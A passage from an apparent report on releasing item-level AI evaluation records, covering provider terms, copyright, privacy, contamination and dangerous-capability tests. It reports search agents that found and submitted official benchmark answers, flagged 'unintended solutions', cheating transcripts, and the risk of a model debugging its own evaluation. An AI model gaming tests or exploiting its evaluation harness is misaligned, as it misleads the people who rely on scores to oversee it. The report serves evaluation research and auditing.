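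That episode also shows what evaluators fear, since a stranger misread their files and attributed the problem to them in writing. The correction came because Singh had promised an independent check before anyone quoted the numbers. Another critic might not have arranged one, and an evaluator who releases thousands of records can't answer every mistaken reading. A short guide to the fields would prevent some of these errors, but Burnell and colleagues complained that researchers get little credit for this kind of work.

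### Who gains and who loses

The evaluator pays these costs, while other people get most of the benefit. Singh assembled 1,707 comparisons without paying to run any models, because the leaderboard and Red Hat had already paid for the runs. Such reuse is good for science but a little discouraging for a PhD student who has spent a year's budget on model calls and hopes to get several papers from the results. Evaluators have reason to worry that others will publish first, though less so once they have finished their own analysis.

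Fear of exposure lasts longer. A developer has a strong incentive to look for errors that make its own model score too low, and will probably fix them before publication. Errors that raise the score get less attention inside the company, so the mistakes left for outsiders to find are more likely to be embarrassing. Independent leaderboards may be somewhat embarrassed by a corrected score, but they don't lose sales. This may partly explain why the leaderboards in the table publish more than the companies do, although the table is too small and too loosely selected to prove it.

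Publishing outputs can also help an evaluator answer suspicions of favouritism. Xu and colleagues thank six companies for providing access to models, and five of the six had their own models in the ranking. Because the outputs are public, a rival can read how HELM graded every model's answers.

Commercial secrecy is a more convincing reason for withholding agent transcripts than exam answers. A full transcript of a company's agent may contain its system prompt, its tools and the way it divides up a task, all of which a competitor could copy. A model's multiple-choice answers reveal very little. Longer answers fall in between, since a competitor could train models on them. Contracts can also restrict publication, and some tests produce output that is dangerous to share.

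The most likely explanation for the compression audit's results is that nobody asked for more. Reviewers and customers accepted a sentence and a chart, so the people writing the papers and model cards had no reason to prepare anything else. Secrecy and danger can't explain the results, because anyone can download Llama's weights, the benchmarks in the Red Hat claims are public, and the outputs would have revealed almost nothing of commercial value. Several sources also left out basic facts, such as the baseline score or the number of items, that would have taken a line each.

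If that's right, a modest requirement could change practice quickly. Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should state in advance how large a difference would matter, run a paired test, report how many individual answers changed and how many items are needed, and release the item-level outputs. Singh follows this advice and publishes 88 files of outputs from the paper's main experiment. Singh also keeps an earlier release online with its outdated figures, so that readers can see what changed.

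### Who pays for a shared archive

Supporters of release reasonably answer complaints about the burden by pointing out that the evaluator has already paid for the outputs and that converters can do most of the reformatting. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* is accompanied by a published program that checks contributions to OpenEval, and an AI-assisted converter is in development for formats that the existing converters don't cover. With these tools, a researcher who uses a common harness might need an afternoon to release a study's results.

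But the same team distinguishes the work of a single release from the work of pooling many, which requires someone to find contributors, coordinate them, fill gaps in the coverage and maintain the storage. The team considers this too much work for any single research group. It argues that contributors will benefit from everyone else's data, which should encourage more people to join. That incentive is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can use an open archive just as well without doing the work of contributing.

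Grants and sponsorship can fund this work for a while. Schmidt Sciences supported the work on OpenEval, and a Stanford programme for corporate partners funded *HELM Capabilities*. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain and improve the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for the next two years, adding new benchmarks, newer models and automated analysis of all the logs. Those plans are sensible, but two years is short for an archive that may be most useful after the models are no longer available.

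HELM was still adding leaderboards in December 2025, and Stanford CRFM promised the usual access to every request and response in *HELM Arabic* (2025). On 1 June 2026 the whole project went into maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time, and the leaderboards stay online but will get no new evaluations. Two days after the change, the Arabic leaderboard's page received a correction about a bug in its first version, so some maintenance has continued.

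The old records are still useful for studying old models and checking past claims, but they don't cover the models people use now. The Open LLM Leaderboard has also closed, so two of the largest public sources of item-level outputs are no longer updated. Other groups can still run HELM's software, but Stanford CRFM warns that tests may break as companies change their interfaces and retire models. A group that wants to continue the series would need money for model calls and code repairs, and a place to put the results.

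Some HELM data would survive if Stanford closed its storage, because OpenEval holds converted HELM records and the AIMS Lab holds a selection from HELM Safety. But a converted copy may lack details that matter later, as the converted record of Pythia's empty answers did.

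## Terms of service, copyright and personal data

HELM includes outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the companies' terms of service don't prevent publication in practice. But a lawyer advising an evaluator on releasing records will probably raise three kinds of rules. A contract, such as a provider's terms, binds only the people who accepted it. Copyright restricts anyone who copies protected text, even if they have signed nothing. Data-protection law applies to anyone who handles information about identifiable people, which can include a reader who downloads the file.

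### Who owns the outputs

Under the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, customers own the outputs they get through the API. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, a newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The August 2026 copy in its *OpenAI Business Terms* still has the ownership clause. Anthropic's business customers also own their outputs, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

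OpenAI's terms transfer its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer, and in the United States there may be no rights to transfer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a work made entirely by an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, according to Terms.Law (2024), a legal commentary site that updates its pages. The site also reports the US Copyright Office's position that prompts alone don't make someone the author of an output.

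In the US, a provider has little basis for using copyright against an evaluator who publishes a model's replies, and the evaluator can't use copyright to stop others from copying them. An open licence on the file may cover only the parts that people wrote, such as the prompts and notes. Courts in other countries may decide differently.

### Terms on publishing results

OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no clause on benchmark results. In its undated *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about the API but says it may act to protect users if a publication concerns security or misuse. It also asks researchers to report any safety or security problems they find. Applicants for subsidised access through its *Researcher Access Program* must review this policy.

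The 2025 agreement bars either party from using the other's name on its website, media or marketing materials without written permission. Taken literally, this could cover any leaderboard that names OpenAI, and the agreement overrides the publication policy if the two conflict. However, the clause is headed "No Publicity" and seems to be about advertising. The literal reading is unlikely, given the explicit welcome for research.

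The policy also tells people who share outputs on social media, in livestreams or in demonstrations to review each one by hand first. The part about research doesn't repeat this condition, so the policy doesn't require evaluators to abandon a release because they can't review every output. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens, that review would take one person more than 60 years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute.

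The rules also depend on how the evaluator accessed the model. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract output automatically, so an evaluator who uses a script to collect replies from the ChatGPT website breaks them even if the results are never published. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid distributing ChatGPT's spoken replies as sound files, and exclude them from the transfer of output ownership to users. Evaluators who test voice conversations may therefore have to publish transcripts without the audio.

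Companies often revise their terms of service. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, changes the company considered minor took effect on the day it posted them. An evaluator who saves a copy of the terms with the test results can later show which rules applied.

### Public outputs as training data

Anyone who downloads a file of a model's outputs can use them to train a second model to imitate the first, a practice called distillation.

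OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with the company's products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially. An evaluator could therefore train a private grader on GPT outputs. The exemption would no longer apply if the evaluator published that grader with the records, but publishing it would break the rule only if the grader counted as a competing model.

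Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from accessing its services to build a competing product or train competing models. The full clause, archived by ConductAtlas, also forbids them to "support any third party's attempt" to do so. Google's Gemini terms also restrict competing models. Open-weight models come with licences instead, which can be less restrictive. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama".

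The table gives the most natural reading of OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording, which a court might not share.

| What happens | OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Anthropic's commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator posts outputs so that readers can check the scores | No clause against it | Probably allowed |
| An evaluator posts outputs to help others train a rival model | No explicit ban on helping | Possible breach of the ban on support |
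| A customer trains a rival model on its own outputs | Breach | Breach, at least if it obtained them for that purpose |
| A customer trains a rival model on another customer's public file | Unclear | Unclear |
| Someone who never accepted the terms does the same | Not bound | Not bound |

The fourth row is unclear because of how the companies worded their restrictions. OpenAI defines "Output" as what its services return for the customer's own input, and states separately that responses to other users aren't the customer's output. A customer who trains on somebody else's file arguably isn't using "Output". Anthropic's restriction applies to accessing its services, and a person who only downloads a file hasn't accessed them. Both companies would presumably argue for a broader reading.

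An evaluator who publishes records for others to check is probably within the provider's terms of service, even if a stranger later trains a model on those records. The provider may have no contractual claim against the stranger, which gives it a practical reason to dislike published records. The evaluator can ask readers to accept a no-training condition before downloading, but the condition won't bind someone who gets a copy from one of those readers.

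### Testing before release

People who test unreleased models accept stricter terms. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing models such as o3-mini, allow only safety research. They forbid using outputs to train any model, whether or not it competes with OpenAI's. They have no separate clause on publication, so the general terms for business customers apply.

Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, information is confidential if the company marks it as such or if the recipient should reasonably understand that it is. The abilities of an unreleased model would usually qualify, so a tester should get written permission before publishing anything about them. Information stops being confidential once it becomes public through no fault of the recipient, but releasing a model doesn't automatically make public what a tester learned from an earlier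 version.

Both the older terms and the 2025 agreement count a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential information. The clause probably protects customers rather than requiring them to keep their outputs secret, because the same documents make the outputs the customer's property, and owners are free to disclose their own confidential information.

Individual agreements can be stricter. Under METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI may have been able to block METR from releasing transcripts. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain no clause on publishing findings, but participants in its trusted-access programmes may have to accept additional terms. Testers under such agreements have a real duty of confidentiality, but confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold a test of a model that anyone can buy access to.

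### Reasoning that providers withhold

Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and providers often return only a summary of it or nothing. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among other reasons. This is again a concern about distillation, since full reasoning is better training material than a final answer. Anthropic also returns summaries for many of its newer models and describes this as a way to prevent misuse.

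An evaluator who publishes everything the provider returns may still publish an incomplete record, because the provider may return only a summary of the model's reasoning. For example, a summary of GPT-5.2's reasoning on SWE-bench Verified might have left out the parameter that suggested the model had seen the task before.

Hidden reasoning also makes some records look wrong. Providers generally count reasoning tokens as output, so a record can show a ten-word reply and 6,000 output tokens. If the model uses up its token limit while reasoning, as some of the substitute models in CARE-MH did, the reply may be empty. A careful evaluator records whether the reasoning is complete, summarised or missing, and lists its token count separately where the provider reports it.

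Prompting the model to reveal reasoning that is missing from the records is risky. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids extracting data from its services in ways the agreement doesn't permit, and forbids attempts to discover the services' underlying components. The model might also produce a plausible but false account of its reasoning, and only the provider can supply the original text.

### Copyright in items and outputs

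Some tests use licensed exam questions, news articles or passages from books. The evaluator may need permission to send such an item to the provider and to publish it. OpenAI's customers guarantee that they have the rights to submit their input, so a licence that covers only in-house use of an exam may not be enough. Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs for certain "Covered Models", even if it has promised a customer not to retain data. An evaluator whose licence forbids outside copies would have to check whether this applies before running the test.

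If the items can't be published, much of the record still can.

| What the evaluator releases | What it still allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifiers and scores | Paired comparisons and item statistics | Nobody can read the question without a licensed copy |
| Hashes of the items | Readers with a licensed copy can check that it matches | Outsiders can guess short texts and test each guess |
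| Outputs without the items | Re-grading, if the answer key is available | The model may have quoted the item |

In the chair problem, "The total is $1,250.00" reveals almost nothing about the question, but on a reading test the model may copy several sentences from the passage before it answers. An evaluator can remove from the outputs any long runs of words that also appear in the item. Each cut needs a visible mark, or someone who re-grades the file may count a shortened answer as a failure.

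A model can also reproduce copyrighted text from its training data. In the US, fair use permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research. Whether a copy qualifies depends on factors such as its purpose, the amount copied and the effect on the market, so an evaluator can't make a single judgment that covers a million records.

In its service terms, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that distributing an output infringes someone's intellectual property. But the promise doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or turned off relevant safety features. A test of whether a model can recite a novel would probably fall under the first exclusion, and some red-teaming tests under the second. The promise also excludes outputs that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products.

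OpenAI offers no such protection for models in beta. Neither does Anthropic, which also limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is less.

For a recitation test, the evaluator could publish the length of the matching passage, its place in the book and a hash of the text. A reader with the book could compute the same hash from the printed words, but only if the copy is exact.

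Agent transcripts are harder to clear for publication because tool results often contain other people's work. A web-browsing agent, for example, may load whole articles into its log. Under OpenAI's service terms, content retrieved through third-party apps belongs to neither the customer nor OpenAI, and generated code may be subject to open-source or other licences. An evaluator can replace an article with its address, the time of retrieval and a hash, but if the page later changes, nobody can see what the agent read.

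### Personal data in prompts and transcripts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data is personal if someone could identify the person by reasonably likely means, so a file may still be covered after names are removed. Contracts add further limits. An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids distributing people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. OpenAI's customers also need a signed addendum before they send health information protected by US law, so a benchmark built from real patients' notes may face restrictions even before it is run.

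People who agree to take part in a study haven't necessarily agreed to have their records published. A clinical study may record what patients or doctors typed. An uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task such as planning an attack, may record what participants tried to do. If the consent form told participants that only averages would be published, the evaluator needs their permission to publish the conversations later. Getting that permission at the start is much easier than tracing everyone afterwards. The same applies to people paid to rate answers, whose comments and working times may identify them even if their names are removed.

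LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million chatbot conversations from the Chatbot Arena website and a related demo. Users had to accept terms that allowed release, and the researchers tried to remove personal information before publishing. For WildChat, researchers offered users free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to collect and share their conversations. They used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with hashes.

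These safeguards have limits. In a 2024 analysis of WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole letters or files. Such material often concerns other people, who never saw the consent form.

A file without names can still identify people. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users and replaced each user's name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold. The reporters needed several searches to identify her, and they could link them because each carried the same number. AOL soon withdrew the file, but other people had already copied it.

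Evaluation records can have the same weakness. Researchers can use a rater number or a hashed internet address to group one person's entries, which they need to do to calculate standard errors correctly, but a stranger can also use it to piece together a profile of that person. An evaluator who needs the grouping only within one test can assign new numbers for each release, so that nobody can use the numbers to link files from different releases.

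Agents with access to live systems can collect personal data that nobody planned to include, such as a customer's name in a database or an employee's address in an email. They can also print passwords and API keys into their logs. An evaluator can revoke its own leaked key, but it must still search for keys before publishing the logs, because OpenAI's agreement forbids sharing account credentials. Personal data can't be revoked once it is published, so tests with invented customers are much easier to publish than tests on real accounts.

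### Financial models with the names removed

GAUGE, a financial-modelling benchmark by Lu and colleagues, raised copyright, contract and privacy problems. It draws on 1,001 spreadsheets that professional analysts made for commercial work. A data provider licensed them for research, and the licence forbids redistributing them in their original form.

Even when the licence allows access, the spreadsheets need to be checked for personal data. Their subject matter is public market and accounting information, but 180 of the 199 prepared for release needed personal traces removed. In 169 of them, file paths identified the analyst, and 25 contained links to personal cloud storage. Someone reading only the visible cells could easily have missed these.

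The team's program removes such traces from the underlying files, then checks that each spreadsheet still opens and has the same number of formulas. A separate scan of the cleaned files found no remaining problems of the kinds it looks for. Another 2,123 items, mostly names that analysts had given to cells or ranges, went into a queue for human review. Human review makes sense here, since a program can't always determine whether such a label refers to a person.

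The public reports on the process replace the removed text with hashes. This protects long, unusual strings well, but if the team hashed the text without adding a secret value, anyone could test a guess, such as an analyst's email address, by hashing it and comparing the results.

The human test-takers posed a smaller problem. All 55 consented to research use of their de-identified work, and the team collected no identifying information. But the paper plots each participant's average score, and only 12 participants were senior analysts, so someone who knew which analysts took part would have few candidates for each score.

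Lu and colleagues plan to release the cleaned spreadsheets under a research-use agreement and everything else publicly, including the scoring code, the run records and every vote by the grading model. The paper appeared before the release, and they promise links to the files in a future version. The grading model votes five times on each judged criterion, and a tie goes to the lower mark, so votes of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give a result of 1. With the public files, a reader who prefers the average could use 1.2 instead and recompute the ranking without calling a model. Checking whether the votes were justified would require the restricted spreadsheets.

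The public part also includes numbers taken from the licensed spreadsheets, such as each analyst's discount rate. These numbers are easier to release than the spreadsheets because US copyright protects the way someone presents facts but not the facts themselves. However, a licence can forbid what copyright allows, so the evaluator still has to read the licence.

The team withholds the original spreadsheets because the licence forbids their release, and the internal review files to protect privacy, since they contain names and email addresses. It also chooses to keep about 600 other spreadsheets private so that future test items stay out of training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for release "whenever legally and ethically feasible", a condition an evaluator could use to justify almost any refusal. If evaluators named the clause, licence or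 consent form that prevents release, readers could tell when withholding is required and when it is a choice.

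## Test contamination and dangerous content

The spreadsheets that Lu and colleagues keep private for future tests are a guard against contamination, in which test items or their answers reach a model through its training data or through a search during the test. Someone who opposes the release of evaluation records on these grounds has to show three things:

1. The records contain the items, and often the answers.
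2. The published text later gets into training data, or agents find it while they are taking the test.
3. Scores then overstate what the models can do.

A full record includes the prompt and usually the reference answer. Removing the reference answer does little to hide it, because any output that scored full marks contains it. On a multiple-choice item with four options, wrong answers can also reveal it. If three models picked A, B and D and all scored zero, the answer is C.

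### Contamination through training

Training on test items raises scores. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an experiment in which several models got extra training on a benchmark's questions. Their scores rose notably on those questions but much less on follow-up questions, so much of the gain probably came from memorisation. But this is far more exposure than a model would get from a few web pages among the billions in an ordinary training set.

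GSM1k is better evidence about real models. Its makers wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark, and tested the same models on both sets. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites drops in accuracy of up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. One would expect roughly this if those models had trained on the old problems or close copies.

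Other evidence is weaker than it looks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and read the top five result snippets for each. For 13.8% of the questions, the snippets contained both the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording. From this the study estimates that contamination adds about 5.4 points to scores in science and mathematics subjects, but it gets that figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, a factor taken from earlier work. The search supports the second premise by showing that the text is available online, though it can't show how much any model gained.

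Researchers also look for a fall in scores on material that appeared after a model's training ended. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this sign of contamination depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions written by a language model gave very different patterns over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material. Most of the careful work concerns multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to tests in which the model writes out its answer.

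### Answers found by searching

An agent with a search tool can find a benchmark's answers online during the test, even if it never trained on them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official answer and submitted that.

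To check whether the questions with leaked answers were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

How much does this add to a published score? Let *ℓ* be the share of items whose answers the agent finds, *a*₁ its accuracy on those items, and *a*₀ the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. The score is then too high by

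*ℓ*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

If the 15% means percentage points, the inflation on HLE was 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. That could swap two models at the top of a leaderboard, but it is too small to account for search roughly tripling one agent's HLE score.

The estimate could be too low or too high. The detection program looked for web addresses containing "huggingface" and a short name such as "hle", so it missed every other website, and it would have counted an unrelated Hugging Face page with "athletes" in its address. The effect also depended on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

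A later study looked for leaks on any website. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that merely point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Only the last kind reliably helped. Their counts for it give these rates:

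| Benchmark | Questions | Question and answer found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical selection | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

On MedMCQA, the agent scored 87% overall and about 85% on the questions whose answers it hadn't found. Contamination may therefore have added a couple of points, although those questions could differ in difficulty from the rest.

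Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on HLE. Their own counts suggest this is too high.

The figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions for which its searches never pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its overall score by at most two percentage points.

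A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added only two or three points.

### What outputs add to public items

Most of these leaks did not come from evaluation records. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation websites repost them freely. The agent Valyu found none of the MedQA answers, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database. Newer benchmarks leaked through research publications, forums and sites that host datasets.

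The objection to publishing records therefore has to concern the damage they add, which depends on what people can already find.

| Already public | What the records add | Likely extra damage |
|---|---|---|
| Items and answers | More copies, and worked solutions | Small in most cases |
| Items only | The answers, through outputs that scored full marks | Large |
| Neither | Both | Very large, since the test may be useless afterwards |

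There is some damage even in the first row, because extra copies make a search more likely to succeed and a model may learn more from a worked solution than from the answer letter alone. Neither of the two search studies measures how many leaks came from evaluation records, so the size of this extra damage is unknown. It seems unlikely to matter much for a benchmark like MedMCQA.

Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread benchmark data beyond its original source. They asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, and they hid the question's answer in a printed example. They still published the complete logs of their experiments so that others could audit the results.

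### Whether release also helps

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers the contamination objection by arguing that secrecy also causes problems. Developers can't filter test items out of their training data if they don't know which items exist. With standard public records, developers could find and remove the items, and outsiders could look for signs that they hadn't.

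The first half of this reply depends on developers' cooperation. A developer who wants a high score has little reason to filter thoroughly, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Developers who are willing to filter also struggle to do it well. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls decontamination "not an exact science" and suspects that contamination inflated the model's score of 99.79% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. An evaluator could also send developers a list of items privately, so the need for filtering doesn't by itself justify publication.

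The second half is stronger, but much more so for search than for training. An output can hint at memorisation, as when GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that its task description had left out. The position paper treats such signs only as grounds for investigation. A search log is much better evidence because it shows which page the agent opened and what it did next. On MedQA, the Tongyi agent's current answer was right in 8% of cases before it found the official answer and in 90% one turn later. (The first figure is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted turns without an answer as wrong.) They could measure this only because Tongyi's full logs were available. For the commercial agents, they had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages.

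Logs can also provide evidence that a result is not contaminated. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulations of small environments, compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions. It found no shared run of ten tokens in any of 50 instances across two benchmarks. This check was possible only because there were logs, but it would miss a reworded solution, and zero cases in 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 6%.

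Anthropic used a similar check to correct its own scores. In March 2026, an improved detection program flagged 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent results, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. Marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered that score by almost a percentage point, so readers need to know which rule Anthropic applied.

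### Defences and how they fail

A canary string is a unique piece of text that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. This fails if a developer doesn't look, or if someone copies the items without the string. Han and colleagues found many such copies on Hugging Face, including some from which people had deliberately cut the string. Canaries also don't stop an agent from finding the published items during a test. An evaluator who publishes records needs to put the benchmark's canary in them too, because a log of prompts and outputs won't automatically include it.

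Some benchmarks encrypt their files and publish the key next to them. Programs that collect web text for training then pick up only unreadable text, while researchers can still decrypt the items. However, an agent that can download files and run code can also use the key. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption or access controls. Evaluation logs can also expose the items, because the harness has to decrypt each item before sending it to a model, and publishing the log in plain text makes the item readable again.

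Held-out items are less likely to leak to the public, though testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Evaluators can also look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and private items, but this comparison can miss large effects when there are few private items. Suppose a model scores about 80% on a test with 900 public items and 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so contamination could add eight points to the public score without producing clear evidence. With 500 items in each part, it could add about five. The comparison also assumes that the two parts are equally difficult, and outsiders can't check the answer key for items they can't read.

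Delayed release eventually gives outsiders that chance. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" in which even the types of task stay secret until the test. Developers commit to a version of their model in advance, and the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted tasks so that nobody can change them unnoticed. After scoring, the organisers release the tasks and the code.

An embargo protects the first set of scores well, but models trained after the release may have seen the tasks, so every round needs new ones. Errors also stay hidden during the delay, and a one-year embargo would have covered the whole period from the date in Claude Opus 4.1's version name to its retirement. Cruz and Aji's sample rules provide only aggregate logs for models that run on their developers' servers, so readers would have the questions but not the answers of many of the models they most want to check.

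Evaluators can also control what a search agent can reach. Blocking known pages helps until someone posts a new copy. Evaluators can use search engines' date filters to restrict a search to pages from before the benchmark's release, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, conclude that these filters aren't reliable enough for tests of forecasting past events. They recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web. Wang and colleagues likewise want all agents to search the same closed collection. With a frozen copy or closed collection, an evaluator can publish the records without spoiling the next search test, although the text may still end up in training data.

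### Dangerous answers and prompts

Publishing records can ruin a test through contamination, and some records could also help people do harm. To find out whether a model could assist with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, an evaluator has to ask it about such attacks, and a correct answer may be dangerous in itself. Scores make the records more useful to an attacker without expertise, who couldn't otherwise easily tell the model's good advice from its mistakes. Tests of safeguards raise a related problem, since their records contain the prompts that got a model to comply.

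The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) for a series by members of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI bodies. The institute recommends transparency by default, but also recommends withholding datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and enough test items to limit contamination. It doesn't specify how many test items to withhold but thinks it has to be a large share, because developers can generate similar training questions from the ones they see.

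If a dataset is dangerous, the institute wants evaluators to withhold it and publish how they built and validated it, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For tests of safeguards, it suggests a description general enough that readers can't infer the technique. Evaluators can give more detail to the developer, who has to fix the weakness, and to trusted bodies such as government institutes.

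This is sensible advice, though it concerns the design of a test much more than its results. It doesn't treat raw outputs as a separate category, so an evaluator still has to decide what to do with, say, 300 refusals and 20 harmful replies to the same set of questions. The refusals are probably safe to publish if the questions are. Synthetic examples show readers what kind of question the evaluator asked, but the evaluator picks them, and readers can't use them to find mistakes in the real answer key.

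As with contamination, the risk of publishing a record depends on how much it adds to what is already public. Cybench's puzzles already have solutions online, so a transcript of an agent solving one gives an attacker little. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is more dangerous before the developer fixes the weakness, which is a good reason to delay publishing it. But nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

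Current practice is cautious. CAISI, the US institute, didn't publish the transcripts from its search for cheating, some of which were of hacking tests. Anthropic summarises its biology results for Claude Opus 4.6 in general terms. It reports that the model did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to participants in a trial with experts, and that it still made critical errors that would have caused the procedures to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but said this conclusion was less clear than it would have liked.

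To check that conclusion, a reader would want to know which errors the experts considered critical and whether the experts were right. But a list of the errors in a failed procedure also shows how to fix it, so there are good reasons not to publish the list. Many dangerous-capability tests have the same problem, so the claims with the most at stake are among the hardest for the public to verify.

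Developers' incentives make this worse. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, unlike one on an ordinary benchmark, benefits the developer, because it lets them release the model with fewer restrictions. A harness that fails to recognise correct answers, like the one that scored "$1,250.00" as zero, would make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer would have less reason to look for the fault.

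Anthropic tries to avoid underestimating its models by testing versions without the usual safety training, so that refusals don't hide ability, and by basing its assessment on the best scores from any version. But it also reports using Claude Opus 4.6 itself, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic doesn't think this posed a significant risk, partly because it found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could exploit such an arrangement, and an outsider couldn't rule that out from a summary alone.

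## Partial and controlled release

Evaluators who can't publish a full record can publish part of it or show all of it to a few people. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has them explain which alternative they offer (such as a representative sample, controlled access or a way to run the test locally) and what limits remain. These limits vary a lot because different checks on a score need different parts of the record.

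In the table below, an item keeps the same anonymous identifier for every model, and outputs come with their scores and extracted answers.

| What outsiders get | Paired tests | Item analysis | Re-grading | Extraction errors | Unintended solutions | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-model scores with anonymous identifiers | Yes | Difficulty and discrimination | No | No | No | Almost nothing about the items |
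| The same scores with item features | Yes | Also comparisons by topic, length or answer type | No | Hints only | Hints only | The make-up of the test |
| Outputs without the items | Yes | Difficulty, discrimination and shared wrong answers | Only with the answer key | Most | Some | The answers, and anything the model quotes from an item |
| A random sample of full records | Only on the sample | Usually too few items | Only on the sample | Common ones | Common ones | The sampled items |
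| Everything, for vetted researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything, if one of them leaks it |
| Everything, for one independent body | By that body | By that body | By that body | By that body | By that body | Everything to the body, and its report to the public |

The difficulty and discrimination figures in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* come from scores alone. Item features, such as the large answers in the chair problem, can narrow down the cause of a failure but rarely establish it. They can be very useful for other purposes. For example, human task time is the only item feature outsiders need from METR's public data to refit its curves.

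Readers can often spot extraction errors from the outputs alone, without the questions. For example, if the output is "The total is $1,250.00" and the extracted answer is 00, the extraction clearly failed. An agent's transcript is harder to separate from its task, because the agent's commands and notes tend to restate the task. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the outputs may be the most dangerous part, so an evaluator would do better to publish the scores instead.

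### A confidential test of 300 items

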